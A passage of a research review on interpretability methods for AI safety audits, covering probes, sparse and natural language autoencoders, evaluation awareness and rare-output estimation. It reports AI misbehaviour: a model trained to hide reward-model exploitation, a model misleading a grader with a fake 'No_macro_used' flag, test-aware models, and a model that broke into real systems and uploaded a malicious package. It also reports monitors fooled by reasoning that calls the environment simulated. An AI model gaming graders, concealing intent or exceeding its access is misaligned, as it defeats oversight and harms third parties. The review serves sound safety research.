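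The same probes did well at detecting sabotage by agents. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent also pursues a hidden side task, the probes' best AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that saw only the agent's actions. At a false alarm rate of 1% per step, one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a Kimi K3 monitor did, on SHADE-Arena and a second benchmark. However, the agents had instructions to carry out the side task, so this is still instructed deception. That rate also means about ten false alarms in a harmless run of 1,000 steps, and Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in practice. Detectors may also fail when a model is optimised against them.

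### Probes and sparse autoencoders on the same tasks

A sparse autoencoder's latents can't contain information that the activation vector lacks, but they could make a concept easier for a classifier to learn from fewer or noisier labels. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Classifiers trained on latents outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results.

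Wu and colleagues also found in *AxBench* (2025) that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at both detecting and steering concepts. The difference between class means was among the best detectors. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than classifiers built on autoencoder latents, particularly on kinds of prompts absent from training. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority, partly because of this result.

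*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the verdict on steering and reports that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. For detection, the main reply is that these comparisons favour probes because they use concepts that are already named and labelled. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

An evaluator with transcripts of sabotage and of honest work could look for latents that are more active in the sabotage, then read descriptions of them. This might reveal a warning sign that nobody had thought to label, but it would also produce many false leads. In a dictionary of 65,000 latents, about 650 would pass a statistical test at the 1% level by chance, so the evaluator would have to check each candidate on new transcripts. Once a concept has a name and some labelled examples, the evidence so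 far favours training an ordinary probe to detect it.

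## What have interpretability audits of whole models found?

Audits of whole models have uncovered a goal that researchers planted, traced odd behaviour to faulty training data, and found signs that models suspect they are being tested but don't say so. They have been much less conclusive about what a model believed when it did something harmful. Audits are easiest to judge when someone already knew the answer.

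### Searching for a planted goal

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden goal, then challenged four teams who didn't know the goal to find it. The goal was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained. It first read invented documents about an Oxford study, which had supposedly found that all reward models share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases in pursuit of its goal and to conceal that it was doing so.

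The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed. The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing the goal, so their success doesn't show what the autoencoders contributed on their own.

Bricken and colleagues later gave the same problem to an automated auditor, a language model with investigative tools. It could find the goal using an autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that autoencoders may therefore work mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data. Such a search would help little if the harmful data were very rare, or if no particular documents had caused the problem.

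### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are Anthropic's attempt to read such a goal from the activations themselves. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and outputs a vector. If $h$ is the original vector, $z$ the text and $\hat h(z)$ the rebuilt vector, training makes

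$$\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2$$

small on average. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several explanations of the same vector, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The verbaliser writes nonsense without initial training, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read passages of text, without seeing any activations, and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this stage and 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

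The two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But an explanation can lead to a good reconstruction without being true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "king" whenever a passage was about a queen, and "queen" whenever it was about a king. The reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild both vectors perfectly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Starting from sensible summaries makes such a swap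 unlikely, but it doesn't prevent smaller errors.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence of this gap from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's explanations identified the correct activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

### The same audit without the training data

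In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the planted goal and gave a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to an automated auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained the NLA only on generic text, but it started as a copy of the target model, with everything that model had learned. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA found the goal in 12–15% of runs. Auditors without one found it in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

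In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the NLA's explanations of the reply, some of which described the behaviour as exploiting known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and using it did not reliably improve the auditor's chances of success.

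A 13% success rate is still useful because an auditor can try repeatedly. If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75% of the time, compared with 26% at a 3% success rate. However, an auditor who didn't know the answer would have to recognise the right report among the ten.

The NLA also had an advantage in this test that it wouldn't have in a real audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on the layer where earlier research had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor working on an unfamiliar model would have to guess the layer or train several NLAs, which takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning stage of training an NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

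Reading the training data still worked well when auditors had access to it. Auditors that could search the text from the first stage of training often found the invented Oxford documents almost immediately, and adding an NLA did not help them. Auditors did worse when they had the data from all stages, because they assumed the problem came from later training and searched there.

Anthropic built the target, the NLA and the auditor, and it used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the reports. Two of the researchers first adjusted the grading instructions until the grades matched their own judgement on 22 reports. The test would be more convincing if outsiders planted the goal and graded the reports.

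An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training may not need an NLA. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off. The method requires no trained dictionary or labels. The work came from Anthropic's fellows programme but used models with public weights, so other researchers can check it.

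### Findings on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, without knowing what it would find. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the reply's language long before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

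This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, which would teach the model to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most persuasive of their case studies because the explanations led to a hypothesis that the researchers could check without the NLA.

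In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this and showed that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result. The explanations did mention deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model noticed the discrepancy, and they see no evidence that it had planned to deceive anyone.

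A third case tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to Claude's activations, which made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. However, small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

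NLA explanations also gave reason to suspect that Claude Mythos Preview had tried to mislead a grader. In a training task that forbade macros, the model used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead the grader, but the model's written reasoning did not mention any such intent.

### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. One explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that contained nothing like it. Another correctly described a passage as being about Korean historical records but named a source the passage did not mention. On ordinary text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.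 They therefore looked for repeated themes when reading explanations.

Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These checks also cover only claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the original. Claims about what the model suspects or intends can't be checked this way, and nobody knows whether their error rate is similar.

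More training doesn't necessarily reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat, while *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it grows during ordinary NLA training on three families of open models. Lek and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the reconstructor giving a single best guess. Suppose one explanation implies that a number is either $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability, and another implies a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best guess is 0 in both cases and the average squared error is 1, so training rewards these different explanations equally. Lek and colleagues instead trained the verbaliser on how probable its explanation makes the actual vector, which slowed the growth in false claims.

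In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can reveal hidden knowledge, a hint that misled a model, and a fabrication that the model didn't admit. All the scores improved early in training, but some fell when training continued, so a developer can't use reconstruction accuracy alone to decide when an NLA is ready for an audit. Using several layers and tokens at once improved the results.

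### Suspecting a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests gives Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often a model seemed aware of being tested on 16 evaluations. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any explanation referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It was under 1% on conversations with ordinary users.

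A transcript counts as aware if any of its 50 explanations mentions a test, so chance mentions can inflate the measure. If 1% of explanations mentioned a test by chance, about 40% of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate for ordinary users suggests that chance mentions are rarer than that, but benchmark questions look more like tests and could produce more of them. Some explanations named SWE-bench. Recognising a familiar benchmark is a kind of evaluation awareness, but it needn't affect how the model behaves.

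The researchers also tried to change the model's suspicion to see whether the measure changed with it. When they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry question into a casual message from someone in a laboratory, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards or away from a "this is a test" direction also changed the measure as expected. The steering result is weaker evidence, because the NLA may simply have been detecting the direction that the researchers had added.

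The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written statements did, and even tokens next to those statements often had explanations that didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Evaluators mainly want to know whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, and finding out requires suppressing that suspicion. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model behaved worse in some tests, so its good behaviour there may have depended partly on the suspicion. But pushing activations far enough in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so the comparison has to include equally strong pushes in random directions. As cheema's criticism of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card shows, published evidence on the size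 of the effect is still limited.

The usual way to oversee an AI agent is to have another language model read its actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in May 2026 that this kind of oversight was likely to weaken. Taylor and colleagues had already reported weakening in December, and the institute's tests of new models since then had shown it too. NLAs can't simply replace this oversight, because each explanation takes about 500 tokens to write, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million.

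### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those machines to enter a security company's database.

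Throughout, the model's reasoning described the internet as simulated. In its first report, in July, Anthropic largely took this reasoning at face value. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) lists the company's remaining questions, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real, and includes interpretability among the methods it planned to use to answer them.

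The September assessment found 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 (19%), the NLA's explanations indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text suggested this. A second tool measured how closely activations resembled those that usually come before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of the tokens in sentences about a simulation, versus 8.2% in comparable text.

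These figures could also arise because the model was processing real web pages and databases, which an NLA could describe as real even if the model had not concluded that they were. A useful control would be to run the same NLA on a simulated exercise and count how often it produces the same claim.

Anthropic then asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could do harm, and examined the replies that denied it. In 103 of these 2,430 replies (4%), the NLA's explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may only have summarised the text.

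An unreleased research model that had broken into another company's system showed a similar pattern. In 225 of 300 replies, the model wrote that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those it carried on. The rationalisation signal appeared in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable signal in replies where the model treated the target as real and stopped. If that comparison covered only the other 15 replies, it is weak evidence of a difference, because at the same rate there would be about a 50% chance of finding no signal in any of them.

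Experiments that changed the evidence shown to the model were more informative. When Mythos 5 saw clearer signs of a real network just before it committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence without the preceding context, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

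Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It calls the interpretability results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements misrepresented its internal state. That assessment seems right. The interpretability results agree with the other evidence, but the conclusion would be much the same without them.

The incident shows why monitors need something besides written reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because references to a simulation in the reasoning led it to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

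Anthropic was again investigating its own models. It has also given METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation, initially for eight weeks.

### Two changes of strategy

For years, interpretability research mainly aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks by splitting them into understandable parts and explaining how those parts produce behaviour. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described its move away from that aim in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team says it now chooses problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe and where its skills give it an advantage. It measures progress by results on concrete tasks.

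One reason was that simple methods kept working. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where adding a single direction to the activations was more effective than complex methods. The team had already given sparse autoencoders a lower priority for a similar reason. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

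Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, with more emphasis on urgency. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The incidents had created demand for investigators who could work out why a model misbehaved. Written reasoning was also becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

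Both teams have judged that full reverse-engineering is unlikely to arrive soon enough to help with the models they are releasing now, though neither has shown that it is impossible. Anthropic still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training. Work on parameter decomposition also continues, though so far only on small models.

The practical methods still depend on the older ones. An NLA is itself a large neural network that nobody fully understands, and it can't show which part of an activation led to a particular claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to check the NLA's account of the rigged calculator. Attribution graphs came out of the effort to trace a model's computation step by step.

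## How can a safety-relevant quantity be present and still go unmeasured?

A model can represent something that matters for safety while every measurement misses it. The property may be too rare for a dictionary to learn, or account for so little of the variance in the activations that a good reconstruction omits it. Standard similarity scores can also fail to show which features two models share, and some properties have no reliable labels. These problems add to the ones described earlier, in which different feature patterns produce the same vector, only a nonlinear readout can recover the information, or a backup copy hides the effect of an ablation.

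### Features too rare for a dictionary

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some latents responded to security flaws in code, sycophantic praise, secrecy, biological weapons or biding one's time before a betrayal. In one test, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have forgotten it, although a transformer can't do this. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers held that latent at twice its highest observed value, the model revealed the word and admitted that it couldn't forget it.

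Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of such latents, since the model was trained on many stories about betrayal. Shi and colleagues add that the examples are selected successes with hand-tuned steering strengths, so they don't show how well the latents would work as detectors.

The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues then checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept's frequency in the training text largely determined whether it had a latent. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, that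 was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

Suppose a safety-relevant feature is active on one token in 100 million. By this rule, a dictionary would need about 100 million live latents to have an even chance of including it, eight times as many as the largest dictionary had. Shi and colleagues report that two recent studies trained each dictionary on 500 million tokens, which would contain the feature only about five times. Even a latent that matched the feature perfectly would probably count as dead, because it would have only about a 10% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million tokens. Yet the feature would be active about 1,000 times a day in a service that processed 100 billion tokens daily.

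Several latents together can describe a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City. Latents can also respond to inputs unlike their training data. These dictionaries learned only from text, but many of their latents responded to matching images. But the text included no conversations in the model's chat format, so a state that arises mainly when the model acts as an assistant would be even rarer in training than in use. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. With their method, finding them all would take much more compute than training the model.

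To test whether rarity is the problem, an evaluator can add examples of the property to the dictionary's training data and see whether a latent appears. In the hidden-goal audits described earlier, an autoencoder helped the automated auditor only if its training data included the invented documents. Anyone who can write many such examples could also use them to train a probe. With only a few examples, a latent may work better. When Templeton and colleagues computed directions from the same few prompts they had used to find their latents, most of those directions failed to steer the model as expected, even where the latents succeeded. Rarity is therefore most harmful when nobody knows what to look for, which is when sparse autoencoders are supposed to be most useful.

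### Small components with large effects

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a "workspace" shared by many specialised brain processes. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

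They first measured how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and later ones ($t' \geq t$), averaged over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

The Jacobian lens combines $J_\ell$ with the output head to get one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider", for instance, is the one in which a small change most increases the model's average tendency to output "spider", now or later.

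Gurnee and colleagues then split each of many concept vectors into a workspace component and a remainder. The workspace component was the best approximation of the vector that used at most 16 of these directions with positive weights. It held a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance.

To compare the effects of the workspace component and the remainder, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token, they swapped one of these parts of the chosen concept's vector for the same part of another's, such as soccer's for rugby's. The new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the workspace component, and in 5% when they swapped the remainder.

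The comparison rescaled both changes to the same size. In the original vectors, the remainder is almost four times as long as the workspace component ($\sqrt{93.5/6.5} \approx 3.8$), so the percentages measure the effect of equal changes rather than each part's normal contribution. Size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because in a related test, adding the remainder to the activations rarely made the model report the concept, even at several times the strength. It is also unsurprising that directions chosen for their effect on the model's words control what it says.

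The results for reasoning are more informative because the concept never appears in the output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 90 questions of this kind, Gurnee and colleagues also built a probe for the unstated step without using the lens, and split it in the same way into a workspace component and a remainder. The workspace component held roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance. Swapping it produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the workspace component from changing in response.

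The workspace component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in whole activation vectors, so an autoencoder that explained 90% could in principle omit all of it. Shi and colleagues point out that the study didn't test whether real autoencoders do this. An evaluator could test this by replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking a behaviour that depends on the property in question. Average prediction loss would be a poor substitute because most tokens may not depend on that property.

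The lens misses some information that the model uses. When Claude continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but no character counts appeared in the lens, and changing the counts along the lens directions didn't move the line breaks. When Claude was asked how long a line was, the counts did appear, and changing them changed its answer. A harmful habit as automatic as breaking lines might therefore never show up in the lens.

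The models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication of the study. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model but doesn't test the percentages.

### Models that pack the same features differently

A developer who has audited one model may want to know whether the findings apply to its successor. Two common similarity scores, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), seem suited to this. Both measure whether inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

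Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that these scores also depend on how each model packs its features. Let $W_a$ and $W_b$ hold the feature directions of two models, and let $G_a = W_a^\top W_a$ and $G_b = W_b^\top W_b$ hold the dot products between those directions. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, both scores are approximately

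$$\frac{\sum_{ij} (G_a)_{ij}\,(G_b)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (G_a)_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (G_b)_{ij}^2}}.$$

A small example shows how this can mislead. Model A stores features 1 and 2 in opposite directions along one axis and gives feature 3 its own axis. Model B stores the same three features but pairs 1 with 3. Model C stores features 1 and 2 as A does but lacks feature 3.

| Models compared | Features in common | Similarity score |
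|---|---|---|
| A and B | All three | 0.60 |
| A and C | Two of three | 0.89 |

If feature 3 were an intention to deceive, the developer would pick the wrong pair by relying on the scores. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in larger simulations, where lightly compressed models that shared only some features could score higher than heavily compressed models with identical features. When two models store the same $d$ features along independent random directions in $m$ dimensions, the score is about $m/(m+d)$, which is only 0.09 for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions.

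A high similarity score can be just as misleading. If one model stores 1,000 features along perpendicular directions and another stores all but one of them the same way, their score is 0.9995.

In simulations, Liu and colleagues largely restored the similarity by comparing the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of the raw activations. The evidence from real networks is weaker. In most of the pairs of layers they tested from the image models DINO and CLIP, one layer's latents predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did. But they had trained each pair's autoencoders to reconstruct both layers from either layer's latents, which could produce the improvement even without superposition. Real networks may also pack their features in similar ways, as they do when correlations in the data determine the geometry, and the similarity scores would then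 be less distorted.

Learned dictionaries can also introduce false differences between models. Shi and colleagues report that some crosscoder latents that seemed to exist in only one of two models were partly products of the training objective. For a named property, it is safer to train probes on both models with the same labelled inputs and compare the probes' accuracy. An evaluator can then intervene in each model to test whether both use the property in the same way.

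### Knowledge that nobody can label

Training and testing a probe requires labels, but for some questions the model may have information that the people supplying the labels lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that predicts what cameras will show and searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The predictor would then have information about the tampering that a person watching the footage would lack. The problem is how to train the system to report that information.

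Suppose developers train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They want it to report what the predictor represents, but it could instead learn to predict what a person would conclude from the footage. If the footage is accurate in all 10,000 training cases, both kinds of reporter score 100%. If ten cases include tampering that the labellers don't notice, the reporter that predicts people's conclusions still scores 100%, while the intended one scores 99.9%. Training on these labels would favour the wrong reporter.

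According to Gerlach's announcement, Christiano later gave a talk on the problem, arguing that solving even the easiest cases would do much to make powerful AI safe to deploy. In these cases, people can be fairly sure what the model knows and can easily put it into words. EleutherAI's research project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes the most common approach to the problem as some version of asking the model what it thinks.

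Another response is to do without labels. Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 to look for a direction that gives consistent answers to a statement and its negation, so that if one reads as true, the other reads as false. Truth has this property, but so do many other things, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt who believes the statement and so rejects its negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition, and showed experimentally that the method can find a more prominent feature instead of the model's knowledge.

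Researchers can also create cases where they know the answer but the model gives a different one. Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes when a certain name appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without the name could usually still read the correct answer. The lie-detection tests with planted beliefs, described earlier, are similar. These results suggest that probes can sometimes read a model's knowledge even when its answers are wrong. They are weaker evidence about questions that no person can answer, because the researchers had to know the answers to score the probes.

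A direct test is to withhold evidence from the labellers. In the vault example, the labellers would see footage from one camera, and only the experimenters would see footage from a second. If the reporter still agreed with the labellers when the second camera showed they were wrong, it would have learned to imitate them. Passing the test would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show what the reporter does when no second camera could reveal the truth.

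### The probability of a rare harmful output

Some quantities can't be read from any one activation vector. For example, the probability that a model produces a particular harmful output depends on the whole range of inputs it might receive. Random testing is a slow way to estimate this probability. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean 100 failures a day.

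Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested faster methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Their stand-in for a harmful output was a token that was the model's top prediction on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. A random sample of that size has only about a 6% chance of containing a one-in-a-million event. Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs. That many inputs would produce only about four examples of the rarest events, so the estimates for those events are rough.

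Their more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the event more common and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right].$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution, $M(x)$ is the model's output and $t$ is the chosen token. Suppose one phrase always triggers $t$, nothing else does, and the phrase appears in one input in a million. If $q$ includes the phrase in half the samples, each success gets a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$. Half the samples succeed, so the average is the correct $10^{-6}$. But the method has to find the phrase first. If the phrase is a secret password, the search will probably fail and the estimate will be zero.

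The alternative is to extrapolate from ordinary activations, which doesn't require an input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recorded vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes that the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. For example, suppose the output requires both parts to be large, and each is large on one input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, the output has a probability of one in a million. If they are never large together, its true probability is zero, even though the parts could still be almost uncorrelated.

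Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation overall, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because a developer could use it to train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it. Importance sampling offers little beyond ordinary adversarial training, because both depend on finding such inputs.

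*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If the chance of reaching each threshold from the previous one is one in ten, the chance of passing six is one in a million. The method starts with ordinary activation vectors, discards those below the first threshold, copies the rest and moves the copies slightly before trying the next threshold. The moves keep the vectors plausible under a distribution fitted to real activations. The estimate can still be wrong if the model's inputs never produce some of the vectors this distribution allows.

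Which method is better depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with the loss

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method can do better under scores that penalise underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. When both errors were penalised about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied in the two-layer one. For a catastrophic failure, an overestimate seems preferable to an underestimate.

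This loss is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu introduced a loss that stays finite, so they could compare the methods without this adjustment.

These experiments are still far from a test of a deployed model. They concern single tokens, small networks and artificial inputs, whereas a harmful action may take thousands of tokens, and a judge may be needed to recognise it. Their results also depend on the assumed distribution of inputs, which an attacker can change.

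### Guarantees about the worst case

A guarantee that covered every permitted input would not depend on the input distribution. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme aimed at such guarantees. They want to borrow from renormalisation, a set of methods in physics for describing a system at a coarse scale while tracking the effect of discarded detail. For example, an engineer can predict how a gas behaves from its temperature and pressure without following each molecule.

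For a neural network, the coarse description might consist of a manageable number of features, and the guarantee would limit how much everything else could change the output. Suppose the discarded part of an activation has length at most 0.3, and changing the activation alters the gap between the scores of a safe and a harmful answer by at most 5 per unit of length. The discarded part can then change the gap by at most 1.5, so if the safe answer leads by 2, the discarded part cannot reverse the result. However, a limit that holds for every input may be too large to rule anything out.

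Greenspan and colleagues propose a plan but have not yet produced such a bound for a language model. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right notion of scale for a neural network. In physics, scale is usually distance or energy, and effects are mostly local. The analogy to physics might fail for backdoors, where a short trigger phrase can look like negligible detail on ordinary text but determine the model's entire response when it appears.
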